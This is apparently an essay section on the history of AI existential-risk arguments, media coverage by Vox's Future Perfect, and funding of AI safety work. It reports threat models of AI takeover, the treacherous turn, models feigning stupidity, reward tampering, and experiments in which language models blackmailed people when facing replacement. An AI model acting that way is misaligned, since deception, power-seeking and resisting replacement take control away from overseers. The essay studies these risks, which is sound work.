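The central idea in ARCHES is "prepotence". A prepotent technology would change the world at least as much as humanity has, in a way that humanity could not stop. Such a technology would not need superintelligence, or even human-level intelligence. Critch and Krueger wrote that a misaligned prepotent technology might come into use because developers failed to coordinate, did not recognise what they had built, or released it by accident or on purpose. They also described underlying social conditions that worsen these risks, including development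 races, the loss of people's economic role, and human enfeeblement, in which people come to depend on machines for things they once did themselves.

They then examined 29 directions for technical research, 12 of them about the simple case, and discussed how each might do harm as well as good. They did not argue that catastrophe was likely. They wrote for AI researchers who already had some interest in the subject, and said they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk explicitly and at length. One explanation they gave was that sensational media coverage had put academics off. Their choice of readers was sensible, since Vael Gates, who interviewed about 100 AI experts in 2022, concluded that machine-learning researchers prefer technical material by their own colleagues to philosophy.

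### The second species

Ngo went the other way and tried to rebuild the central argument from as few assumptions as he could. His *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), whose title refers to artificial general intelligence, has four main steps:

1. People will build AI systems much more intelligent than themselves.
2. Those systems will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with ours.
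4. They will therefore gain control of humanity's future.

Ngo called this the second species argument, because humans would be in the position that chimpanzees are in now. The argument leaves open whether progress is sudden and whether there is one system or many. He focused mostly on the second and third steps, asking what kind of training would produce a system with large-scale goals.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy found the comparison with chimpanzees suggestive but far from airtight. He pointed out that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. He also noted that chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved, while people will have a good deal of say in how they build AI. He still thought that creating agents much more intelligent than humans was "playing with fire",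 and his own analysis is closest to Ngo's.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith wanted an argument that people could dispute step by step. It concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some kind of work that brings power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain by having power over people. He assigned a probability to each premise, assuming all the earlier ones were true, with 2070 as the deadline.

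| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a bearable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong reasons to do it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power are much harder to make than ones that will but still look worth using | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
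| Losing power in this way is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. It rises to about 8% if we assume that people do build such systems, which means dividing by the first 65%. The closest figure in Ord's calculation is his 20% chance of losing control once AI surpasses humans, so Carlsmith was less pessimistic about what would happen after such systems were built.

Much of the doubt about the second premise comes from Drexler's scenario, in which collections of specialised systems do most of the work. Carlsmith's two 40% figures reflect his belief that people often catch and correct mistakes. He expected ordinary testing to reveal many faults before release. A trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would still be far from the end of human control. Like Russell, he mentioned the cutbacks in nuclear power after accidents, and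 he added that people have mostly refrained from cloning humans. A bad enough AI accident might lead to laws and treaties that look impossible now. Correction could still fail if AI abilities grew too fast, or if safe systems cost so much more that careful developers lost out to careless ones.

Some critics think that multiplying the probabilities of six premises biases the answer downward. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called this the multiple stage fallacy. A cautious person may be unwilling to go above 80% for any premise, however certain it is. Six premises at 80% give 26%, and splitting the same argument into ten lowers the answer to 11%. People also find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier premises have come true. The fifth premise should look far more likely than it does today in a world where dangerous systems are much easier to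 build than safe ones and have already done a trillion dollars of damage. The conclusion can also be true when a premise is false, for example if somebody builds a dangerous system out of curiosity.

Carlsmith discussed all three problems. He said he would add a percentage point or two to account for the last. To check the others, he reduced the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and got 4.6%. He more or less conceded that this was a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of his six premises. He also answered that a short argument can hide how many things have to go wrong. That is fair, since some outcomes do require many conditions. And if multiplying the probabilities gives a biased result, the remedy is to make better conditional estimates rather than guess the total.

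In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the separate premises. Raising just the two 40% figures to 56% would be enough to roughly double the total. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also warned that most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues who already worried about it.

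The premises have lasted better than the number. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sorted the evidence using claims closely based on the premises. It also specified that deceptive behaviour depends on a system knowing that it is an AI and being able to tell whether it is in training or in use.

Carlsmith thought the argument had changed less than Adamczewski suggested. He saw some drift, but he thought the core had always been that powerful agents with bad objectives might have reason to disempower humans, and that a sudden jump had never been essential. This is a reasonable reading of the core, but a less convincing description of *Superintelligence*, where the jump explains why nobody gets a second chance.

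### What the researchers believed

By 2020 there were enough competing stories that Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked their colleagues which ones they believed. That August they wrote to 135 people at leading AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 answered. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) asked respondents to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five causes and "other".

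The causes were a sudden takeover by one system, as in *Superintelligence*; each of the two parts of Christiano's story; a war that AI made worse; and deliberate misuse. The median answer for each of these five was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other" it was 20%. Few researchers thought all five were about equally likely, and the medians were similar because different researchers favored different causes. Nearly two-thirds gave 10% or less to at least three of the options, and every option had at least one researcher who gave it 70% or more.

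The respondents were not very sure of their answers. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0, for answers picked at random, to 6, for being as certain as one is about the odds of a fair die.

Most respondents (69%) said they considered the sudden takeover less likely than they had in their first year in the field. This is the best evidence that the shift Adamczewski described had occurred in people's beliefs as well as in blog posts. It doesn't prove that they had come to doubt a rapid jump, because they may have learned of other disasters that could happen first. The median respondent still gave 50% to the sudden takeover and Christiano's two stories combined, so misaligned systems remained the largest single worry.

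The survey didn't measure how likely a catastrophe is, because respondents had to assume one. Its definition of catastrophe was also so broad that it technically included a nuclear war that a well-designed AI would have prevented, and the organisers admitted that they didn't know whether respondents had read it that way. Clarke and his colleagues had surveyed only people who already worked on the problem. Scott Alexander, in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, contrasted this with earlier surveys of AI experts, in which people who thought the question silly may not have replied.

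Disagreement among these specialists matters in practice. Better methods for detecting deception would help with Hubinger's problem but do little to prevent a war between states. A treaty might prevent the war but leave companies free to pursue the wrong measures. Donors who backed one remedy were therefore betting on one scenario, and the people best placed to advise them couldn't agree on which. Because specialists worried about different scenarios, a sceptic could not dismiss the concern by refuting *Superintelligence* alone. It is unknown how AI researchers outside the safety field would have divided the probability among these scenarios. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) noted that there was still no data on which scenarios experts find most plausible, and found that many skilled machine-learning researchers had encountered few of the basic ideas of AI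 safety.

### Which predictions later evidence bears on

Experiments from 2025 bear most directly on the claims about trained goals and power-seeking. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) put 16 language models in charge of email at imaginary companies, and models from several developers used blackmail when they faced replacement. These results make Bostrom's point about self-preservation, and the first half of Carlsmith's fourth premise, harder to dismiss. But the researchers had designed the situations to leave few other ways out, and the tests provide little evidence of how often models would behave this way in ordinary use or whether people would fail to stop them.

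By 2026 companies were also selling general-purpose systems that plan and carry out long tasks, which supports Carlsmith's second premise and counts against the strongest version of Drexler's alternative. The first part of Christiano's story is much harder to test, because he predicted that well-informed people would reasonably disagree, while it was happening, about whether anything was wrong.

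## How did Vox's Future Perfect and specialist media keep the subject in print?

Specialists published most of their revised arguments on forums and research sites that few other people visited. Vox, an American news site known for its explainers, had a much larger audience. On 15 October 2018 it launched Future Perfect, a section inspired by effective altruism. Within three weeks, one of the section's writers told readers in *Why Elon Musk fears artificial intelligence* (2018) that the danger was more than "a weird worry of Elon Musk."

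### The first grant and the later ones

Vox writer Kelsey Piper described the first year of the Future Perfect section in *Future Perfect*, a talk at an effective altruism conference in October 2019. Two of her colleagues, Dylan Matthews and Ezra Klein, had once covered the Senate for *The Washington Post*. Matthews would ask whether its procedural disputes were really important, and Klein would answer that if they covered what was important, "we'd never write about anything but malaria." Klein went on to co-found Vox, and when the Rockefeller Foundation offered Vox money for journalism outside the news cycle, the two men used it to start Future Perfect.

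The foundation gave $380,000 over 14 months, according to Nieman Lab's *Will Vox's new section on effective altruism…well, do any good?* (2018). Its spokesman said that lifting people out of poverty would take big ideas, and that the public had an interest in what wealthy new donors were achieving. He didn't mention AI, and none of the three launch-day pieces that Nieman Lab picked out was mainly about it. A foundation that had shown no particular interest in existential risk therefore funded the section's early coverage of it.

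Matthews led the section with Elbert Ventura, Vox's senior policy editor. The first writers were Matthews, Piper and Abby Higgins. Piper had run the effective altruism group at Stanford as a student and had blogged for years. By February 2019 only she and Matthews were writing for the section, and Sigal Samuel was about to join them from *The Atlantic*.

Rockefeller did not renew the grant. Piper said the foundation wasn't unhappy, but that the project had been a stretch for it. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Future Perfect* lists the later major donors as James McClave in 2020, Animal Charity Evaluators (which rates other animal charities) in 2020 and 2021, and the BEMC Foundation from 2021 to 2023. In July 2021, Piper advertised three one-year fellowships in *Vox's Future Perfect is hiring*. Applicants didn't need a background in journalism, because she thought a commitment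 to understanding and improving the world mattered most. By August 2022, the team had nine members.

### Writing without page-view targets

Piper described her working day in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, published as *Kelsey Piper on whether journalists have room to write about important things* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019). On most days she sent her editor about three ideas, wrote up the one or two he liked best, and tried to file before going home. She found ideas in the news, in new research and on effective altruism forums, where she looked for things that seemed to confuse people. If a story proved more complicated than she expected, she could spend another day on it or drop it.

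Journalists on a site funded by advertising also have to think about traffic, and articles about the day's politics bring in a lot of it. Piper's most successful article by then explained why billionaires don't run for president, and it came out on the day of an announcement by Howard Schultz, the former head of Starbucks. A summary of the research on skills programmes in poor countries would not attract as many readers. Many Vox departments had page-view targets, but Future Perfect had none. Vox earned advertising money from its articles, but the section didn't depend on that money.

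Global health needed this protection more than AI did. Articles on global health rarely reached beyond the 10,000 or so people who read almost everything the section published, whereas AI, Piper told the conference, "does pretty well". She said that without grants Vox would still have kept the writers but would probably have moved them towards AI and plant-based meat. The grant therefore helped coverage of existential risk mainly by bringing in people who already knew the arguments. Once they were there, readers' interest might have kept the subject going. The readership for AI articles is also some evidence that interest in the subject outlasted the publicity of 2014–2015, though Vox's readers were hardly typical of the public.

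### Piper's explainer

Piper's main article on the subject, *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*, came out on 21 December 2018. Most newspaper stories of the time quoted Musk or Hawking without explaining the reasoning behind the concern. Piper quoted both in her first two sentences, then explained the reasoning by answering nine questions. She told Wiblin that Vox's method was to imagine what the audience would ask, starting with why they should care. The questions follow roughly the order a doubtful reader would think of them. They begin with what AI is, go on to how it could kill everyone and why nobody could simply switch it off, and end with how worried to be.

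Her first answer was about failures that had already happened, such as biased predictions of reoffending and programs that hack a video game's scoring. Rosie Campbell, who worked at Stuart Russell's centre in Berkeley, linked these to future failures by saying that in both cases people get what they asked for and not what they wanted. Brian Christian built a book on the same link nearly two years later. Both her answer and his book are weak here because they don't explain why a machine would seek power.

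To explain that, Piper used Stephen Omohundro's argument about instrumental goals and illustrated it with a chess program that has a reason to stop anyone switching it off in the middle of a game. She also used a list of misbehaving systems that Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind had collected. In one case, researchers trying to teach simulated creatures to jump measured how high their feet rose from the ground, and the creatures grew into tall poles and did flips.

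Piper's memorable examples support less than she claimed. She wrote that AI systems already worked to preserve themselves and gather resources, though only in the form of "weird glitches in games". The glitches she described show systems exploiting badly written scoring rules, and none shows a system protecting itself. In 2018 the evidence that AI systems would protect themselves was still theoretical.

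Several of the nine questions are objections, such as that advanced AI is too far off to matter. Piper replied that computing power was getting about ten times cheaper every ten years, and that experts can be badly wrong about timing. She borrowed Russell's example of Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than a day after Ernest Rutherford confidently dismissed atomic energy. The example is a reason not to be certain that advanced AI is far off, but it isn't evidence that it will arrive soon.

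In her answer about the off-switch, she condensed Bostrom's treacherous turn and added that a less clever system might pretend to be stupid so that researchers would give it more time and data. She granted that a cautious developer might keep a system off the internet, but argued that because many companies and governments were working on AI, everyone was "at the mercy of the least cautious actor". She responded to the hope that a smart machine would work out morality for itself by arguing, much as Russell later did in reply to Pinker, that understanding what people value is different from caring about it.

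The comparison with climate change is shakier. Piper conceded that the evidence about climate was firmer and the remedies clearer. She then claimed that most AI experts thought AI posed a much larger risk of human extinction than climate change did, but she supported this with the opinion of people who study existential risks, a far smaller group with its own views. She was fairer to the sceptics, quoting Yann LeCun's remark that precautions made sense even if an AI uprising was very unlikely. She concluded that the two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. That was true on the question of whether anyone should do safety research, which by one estimate then occupied about 50 people full time.

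She largely explained the argument as it stood in 2014. She described I. J. Good's intelligence explosion and Bostrom's warning that people must get it right the first time, and ended by comparing advanced AI to a rocket launch. Ben Garfinkel had voiced doubts about these arguments earlier that year, but the nine questions include nothing like them. Newcomers probably had to understand the old argument before they could make sense of the revisions, but Vox's readers were learning it just as specialists were challenging it.

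Piper later revised the opening. In the copy that the blog TheWAY posted six days after publication, she reported a belief that careless use of advanced AI "could end all life on earth." A later version refers to permanently cutting civilisation off from a good future, which is less lurid and closer to what specialists mean by existential risk.

Piper was pleased to hear from people who now had a clear explanation to show others. In November 2020 the EA Handbook (2020), a course of readings for newcomers to effective altruism, included the article in its AI section, so the movement was also using a piece written for the general public to recruit and train its own members. Piper returned to the subject in *AI experts are increasingly afraid of what they're creating* (2022).

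### How much was about AI, and how many people read it?

There seems to be no count of Future Perfect's articles by subject, and even the total is uncertain. In October 2019 Piper said "we write about three to four articles a week", which would be 156 to 208 a year if she meant the whole section. But in February she had said she wrote about four a week herself. If three writers each wrote three or four a week, the total would be about 470 to 620 a year.

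Of ten of Piper's best articles listed with the 80,000 Hours interview, two were mainly about AI: the explainer and one that an AI program had helped to write. Another was about technology making human self-destruction more likely, and a set of predictions for 2019 included some about AI. The other six covered factory farming, malaria nets, aliens, science funding and Jeff Bezos's philanthropy. AI's share of the section as a whole was probably smaller, because AI was one of Piper's specialities and the list was for listeners who already cared about it. When she showed her conference audience the section's front page on a random day, she mentioned stories about the economics Nobel prize, the intelligence of pigs, a basic-income experiment and where to buy plant-based meat.

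Readership varied enormously. Piper said millions of people read the most popular articles, and that one about the backlash against plant-based meat reached 2.5 million in a few days. She gave no figure for any article on AI. Barack Obama recommended some of the section's work, and senators often shared articles about their own policies.

The only effect she could measure was on donations. People who gave about $250,000 in 2018 through GiveWell, which recommends cost-effective charities, named Vox as the reason, though Future Perfect existed for only the last eleven weeks of that year. She told Wiblin she had a vaguer hope for the AI coverage. When a young person decides to work on AI safety, friends and relatives might say it sounds important or call it "that weird Silicon Valley, apocalypse cult thing". She thought general coverage affected which reaction they got. She didn't expect a single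 2,000-word article to change anyone's understanding of a complicated idea.

### Podcasts, blogs and forums

Vox wanted every article to make sense to a smart reader with no background in the subject. The smaller channels were more demanding, and each had a different audience. Wiblin's podcast was for people deciding what to do with their lives, and he introduced it in 2019 as a series about pressing problems and "how you can use your career to solve" them. He gave his guests hours to talk, so the show covered at length both Toby Ord's case for a one-in-ten risk and Garfinkel's doubts about the classic arguments. The Future of Life Institute's podcast more often had researchers explain their own work.

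The psychiatrist Scott Alexander wrote about AI risk on his blog, Slate Star Codex, alongside medicine, politics and whatever he had been reading. His posts on the subject, such as his review of *Human Compatible*, could therefore reach readers who came for other reasons and would never have looked for writing about AI risk.

Researchers themselves posted on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning that Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded in 2009. It had become rather quiet by the mid-2010s. A new team rebuilt it in 2017 and 2018, then opened the Alignment Forum for technical discussion among researchers. Only approved members could post there, but their posts also appeared on LessWrong, where anyone could join the discussion. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* appeared on both sites, and the arguments in its comments helped the field revise its ideas. Beginners could start with the *Superintelligence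 FAQ*, a loose three-part adaptation of Bostrom's book. Like Piper's explainer, it answers a sceptic's questions and relies on famous names for reassurance, in this case Musk and Russell.

Audience figures for these channels in 2016–2021 are hard to find, but the channels mattered mostly because of who used them. Researchers could publish an idea there and get detailed criticism within days, without waiting for a journal or persuading an editor that the subject was worth taking seriously.

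A few general magazines also took up the subject. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That’s a Problem* (2020) presented alignment as an engineering problem to readers interested in science. One of its examples was a self-driving car in San Francisco that had stopped safely, as its programmers intended, in front of an object like a plastic bag. Quillette's *The Apocalyptic Threat from Artificial Intelligence Isn’t Science Fiction* (December 2020) urged people to start planning at once. Quillette often attacks the progressive left, and its readers overlap little with Vox's. Piper had wanted this kind of spread. She told Wiblin that newspapers of every political leaning should cover existential risk policy, and worried that issues could come to seem partisan if only a liberal site wrote about them.

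### Journalism or advocacy?

An obvious objection to Future Perfect is that it was advocacy, with donors paying a group of believers to promote their cause under the name of a news site. Much of the evidence for this comes from Piper herself. She told the conference that she, Matthews and Klein were all effective altruists. She told Wiblin that she had joined because she thought the job was one of the best ways she could improve the world. She disclosed in the explainer that she had given money in 2017 and 2018 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the organisations it describes. She also doubted that an AI desk at another paper would do any good unless it hired people with a background in effective altruism.

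She replied that Future Perfect shared the movement's perspective but didn't belong to it. Just as sports journalists assume their readers care about sport, her section assumed its readers cared about the most important questions in the world. Its name left out effective altruism partly to keep the two separate. If GiveWell turned out to be fraudulently buying yachts, she said, the section would report it in detail. It would probably refuse money from Open Philanthropy or the Centre for Effective Altruism, because readers, and perhaps the writers themselves, might doubt that the writers were free to say what they thought. Rockefeller had given them very little editorial direction. Vox (2026) also promises in its ethics guidelines that philanthropic money does not affect its editorial independence.

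A foundation interested in poverty is an unlikely sponsor of propaganda about superintelligence, which is a good answer to the charge that donors bought the coverage. Later funding was closer to the section's subject matter. In February 2019 Piper mentioned staff at Animal Charity Evaluators among her sources for an article on which kinds of animal advocacy work, and from 2020 the organisation helped fund the section. The money can't have influenced that article, which came first, but the obvious sources for anyone writing about animals afterwards included a donor.

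It is a weaker answer to the charge of bias, since editors who choose writers for their outlook don't need to instruct them. In an especially awkward passage of the 2019 talk, Piper said that publicity about AI might do harm, because readers could conclude that reckless technology companies were the whole problem and that regulation would solve it. In her view, careful developers would face the same unsolved technical difficulties. She asked effective altruists to email her if an article seemed likely to cause problems of this kind. Reporters often ask experts whether they have got something right, but she was also asking a movement whether her coverage helped. She was open about it, though, and she had included LeCun and other sceptics in the explainer.

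### The section and its founders in 2026

Lupa Systems, James Murdoch's holding company, completed its purchase of Vox in July 2026. On 20 August Vox laid off four employees while refocusing on five core areas, as Katz (2026) reported in *Vox.com Lays Off 4 Employees After Murdoch Acquisition*. Four days later Roush (2026) reported in *Walsh departs Vox for Coefficient Giving* that Bryan Walsh, one of Future Perfect's senior journalists, had left, but still described Future Perfect in the present tense.

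Coefficient Giving is the new name of Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker whose money Piper had said the section would probably refuse. Matthews went there too. Coefficient Giving's *Dylan Matthews* gives his starting date as December 2025 and his field as economic abundance and growth, not AI. These moves happened years after the 2018–2021 coverage and can't show that the grantmaker influenced it, but they do show how easily people moved between the section and the movement's largest funder.

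Piper is now a staff writer at The Argument, a liberal magazine that began in August 2025. Its page *The Team* lists AI first among her subjects. The Nation (2025) raised the old objection again, questioning how freely the magazine's writers could work when their pay depended on the goodwill of billionaires. The magazine's backers include Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, whose fortune had paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants.

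## Who paid for the work, and how much?

Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supplied most of the money through Open Philanthropy. The organization moved AI close to the top of its list of causes in 2016, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an article from that September. It had already helped pay for the Future of Life Institute's 2015 research grants, though most of the money for those came from Elon Musk's gift.

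### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Open Philanthropy judges any cause by its importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little other people are doing about it) and tractability (whether more money would help). In May 2016 its head, Holden Karnofsky, argued in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI met all three criteria, though he was much less sure about tractability.

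Karnofsky based his case for the cause's importance on "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as farming or industry did. He put the chance that someone would develop it within 20 years at 10% or more. (Toby Ord's one in ten is the chance of a catastrophe, not of the technology arriving.) Karnofsky expected AI to do more good than harm, but he worried that dictators or terrorists might misuse it, or that a powerful system might pursue a goal its designers had specified badly. He thought a catastrophic accident of that second kind was fairly unlikely, partly because people would take precautions. But he considered the stakes so high that the cause still outranked any of Open Philanthropy's work on American policy.

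He chose 20 years because philanthropy is slow. Donors have to start funding a research field long before people need it, so a technology that might be 20 years away is urgent to them.

When Karnofsky assessed how neglected the problem was, he found only a few organisations working to reduce the risk, most of them connected to effective altruism. Their staff had little contact with mainstream AI researchers, who had little professional reason to take up the subject. The only other large private donor he knew of was Musk, who was by then concentrating on OpenAI.

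Tractability had long been his biggest doubt. He had thought AI would change so much before it became dangerous that early safety research would be useless. He changed his mind partly because he now took seriously the chance that transformative AI would come soon, and partly because researchers had shown him problems they could already work on. In one, a system trained to maximise a reward might tamper with the sensor that reports the reward instead of doing its task. Like Bostrom's treacherous turn, this might not show up in tests. Researchers could already use the systems they had in 2016 to look for designs without this flaw.

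Karnofsky thought the early research would train people who understood both AI and its dangers, even if none of it proved useful. This argument for funding is hard to refute, because a project that fails can still count as having built the field. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser, who had previously run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was still unsure how tractable the problem was when he spoke to a reporter for Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected* three years later.

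Karnofsky also worried that he was in an echo chamber, since his closest advisers and many of his friends already believed in the cause. To check, he and his colleagues asked 35 AI researchers outside their circle for a conversation, and 25 had agreed by the time he wrote. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, but most of the researchers had given the subject little thought, and a few prominent ones who were probably sceptical declined to talk. Researchers who might one day apply for a grant also had a reason to be encouraging. The conversations suggest that AI researchers would tolerate the new funding, but are weak evidence that the researchers agreed with the argument for it.

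### A funder that was wary of publicity

Open Philanthropy had to satisfy only Moskovitz and Tuna, whereas a charity that depends on small donations needs many people to know and care about its cause. Karnofsky (2016), in *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence*, explained that Open Philanthropy also deliberately gave great weight to the judgement of individual leaders and programme officers. Once these few people were convinced, funding could continue even if newspapers stopped covering the subject.

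Karnofsky thought more publicity might do harm. In the May post he complained that the media had already exaggerated the danger, partly because of efforts to raise its profile. He feared that frightening stories would lead governments to regulate too early, which might slow useful technology or drive research abroad. AI researchers who opposed such regulation might then refuse to discuss the risks. He was also cautious about paying people to study misuse, because they would have an incentive to publicize it as much as they could.

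Other organisations were also cautious about public outreach. In a February 2017 guest post for AI Impacts, *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, Sebastian Farquhar found little work aimed at it. He put this down largely to fear of framing the issue badly, and suggested that somebody might fill the gap. So the public heard little of the reasoning behind the concern partly because the people best able to explain it, and the donor best able to pay them, preferred to talk to specialists.

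### How much the field spent

Nobody kept a consistent record of spending, so any series has to combine estimates by different people.

| Year | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Spending by groups explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligence |
| 2015 | $3.3 million | As for 2014 |
| 2016 | $6.6 million | As for 2014 |
| 2017 | $10.5 million | As for 2014, but a forecast made in February 2017 |
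| 2019 | $40 million | Giving by effective altruist donors, based mainly on average grants for 2017–2019 |
| 2020 | $10–50 million | Ord's range for spending on reducing risks from AI |

The first four figures are Farquhar's, though some later writers give his forecast for 2017 as about $9 million. In 2014 almost all the money went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Bostrom's institute at Oxford. By 2016, more than 50 organisations had some kind of AI safety programme, and total spending had nearly quadrupled. Farquhar tried to count money when it was spent, so he spread the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants over several years and assumed that none was spent in 2015.

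Farquhar left out academic work on making software reliable unless the people doing it thought of it as AI safety. He included safety researchers at companies, at a rough cost of $300,000 each. Counting them this way can make the field appear to grow when it hasn't, because several researchers had moved from non-profit organisations to DeepMind and OpenAI, where they cost far more. He estimated that such a move could multiply a person's cost by ten without changing their work.

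The figure for 2019 comes from 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), which calls its estimates "extremely rough". The figure is based mainly on Open Philanthropy's grants, averaged over three years because they were uneven, plus a guess at what other donors gave. Unlike Farquhar's totals, it leaves out what companies spent on their own safety teams.

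At the end of 2016, Farquhar estimated that OpenAI's safety work amounted to roughly one full-time researcher, or about $300,000 a year. A few weeks after he published, Open Philanthropy awarded OpenAI $30 million over three years. A three-year average of grants counts this as $10 million a year, a quarter of the total for 2019, even though most of OpenAI's research was on making AI more capable. Part of the increase from $10.5 million to $40 million therefore comes from counting different things. The field grew in those years, but probably not fourfold.

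Open Philanthropy's own grants continue the series to 2021. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* fitted a straight line to the yearly totals and found that they rose by about $9 million a year from 2015 to 2021, after adjusting for inflation. Its forecasts imply that the line runs from about $3 million in 2015 to $59 million in 2021, with an average of about $31 million a year. But the line explains only 42% of the variation in the yearly totals. With just seven years of data, a slope this steep would appear about one time in nine even if there were no trend.

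Much of the variation from year to year is due to grants that last several years. In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley about $11 million over five years. Recording the grant when it was awarded adds $11 million to 2021 and nothing to the next four years, while spreading it evenly would add $2.2 million to each of the five. The OpenAI grant has the same effect on 2017, so funding can appear to collapse in 2018 although OpenAI was still receiving $10 million a year. Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* explains that Open Philanthropy made its largest AI grant of 2019, a five-year grant to found a policy centre at Georgetown University, but counted it in its review of 2018. Comparing periods of several years is therefore a better way to see whether donors' interest rose or fell.

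### Researchers, students and an old critic

In 2016, Open Philanthropy made one of its first large commitments, giving $5.5 million to start Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, where researchers could develop his idea of machines that learn what people want. The grant met one of Karnofsky's main aims, getting leading AI researchers to work on the problem themselves. Open Philanthropy also funded fellowships for doctoral students in AI, and chose its second group in 2019. A fellowship can influence what a student works on for decades, but it takes years to produce results.

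Open Philanthropy gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute $500,000 in 2016, although it judged that the institute's research agenda had "little potential" to reduce the danger compared with other work it might fund. The institute's mathematical research had little to do with the neural networks that were then transforming AI, and Karnofsky had criticised the institute at length in 2012. The grant was partly a reward for the institute's earlier success in building a community around the problem. Open Philanthropy's list of grants records $2,652,500 for the institute in 2019, more than the institute's whole budget of $1.75 million in 2016.

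### The $30 million for OpenAI

Open Philanthropy's most disputed grant went to OpenAI, then still a non-profit, which was trying to build advanced AI. OpenAI had asked for money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead offered general support of $10 million a year for three years, in a partnership that put Karnofsky on OpenAI's board. He and one other member would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance, and he planned to visit about once a week.

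Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) says the main benefit would come from this partnership, not from the research the money paid for. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, the laboratories that built it would probably have far more influence over the outcome than organisations that only studied the risk. Open Philanthropy considered OpenAI and DeepMind the laboratories most likely to matter. By working closely with one of them, it hoped to encourage safety research there, make that research respectable elsewhere, and learn enough about the field to respond to developments. It had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI as widely as possible, but believed that OpenAI's leaders had since become more cautious.

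The same document discloses that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky had warned a year earlier about the influence of his closest advisers, who included both men. Open Philanthropy argued that personal connections would help the partnership, and these relationships don't show that the grant to OpenAI was a mistake.

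Ben Hoffman criticised the grant early on in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. Open Philanthropy's $30 million was only about 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI expected to have, so some people thought it had got a bargain. Hoffman reasoned that an organisation so rich would not give up a board seat for a sum that hardly mattered to it, and he thought OpenAI must have wanted Open Philanthropy's endorsement as a safety project. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, which made the existing safety organisations look unimportant beside a laboratory that was racing ahead.

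Hoffman's argument relies on the sum being trivial to OpenAI, and later evidence suggests that it wasn't. When OpenAI launched, it said that Musk had committed to eventually give up to $1 billion. He testified in April 2026 that he had given $38 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Visibly irritated on stand, Musk defends his financial commitment to OpenAI* (2026). Open Philanthropy's grant was therefore about four-fifths the size of Musk's total contribution. OpenAI's expenses in 2017 were roughly $32 million, so $10 million would have covered nearly a third of them. Hoffman may still have been right that the grant gave OpenAI respectability, but he can't infer that from the grant's size.

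A larger grant is more open to another objection, that donors worried about advanced AI helped bring it closer. More money let OpenAI run more experiments, any of which might have produced the result that attracted bigger investors. The grant's defenders reply that OpenAI could easily have raised the money elsewhere. They think that without the grant it would probably have looked for investors and set up its for-profit arm sooner than it did, in 2019, so the grant may even have slowed progress towards advanced AI a little. Neither side can show what would have happened, but the defenders have to explain why OpenAI gave a board seat in return for money it could so easily replace. They answer that new companies commonly offer one to a major early backer.

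The grant's value then depends on what Karnofsky did with the board seat. Open Philanthropy had promised to ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did, which is a fair test, but most of what happened on the board is confidential. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped to start the rival company Anthropic. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 and then had to take him back, critics saw further proof that the seat had given Open Philanthropy little control. The episode is evidence of how much power the board had in the end, but it is weaker evidence of whether the bet was reasonable in 2017.

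### Other donors

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, was the next most important regular donor. He is the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which began making grants in 2019. The fund gave about $53 million to AI safety over roughly its first five years, but about $30 million of that came in 2023, so it gave much less than Open Philanthropy up to 2021.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which started in 2017, mostly supported individuals and small groups. Its typical AI safety grant was about $25,000, a tenth of Open Philanthropy's. A grant that size could pay for someone to retrain, or to work alone for a few months on an idea too small or too odd for a large grantmaker. Open Philanthropy was one of the fund's donors, so adding the two grantmakers' totals together counts some money twice.

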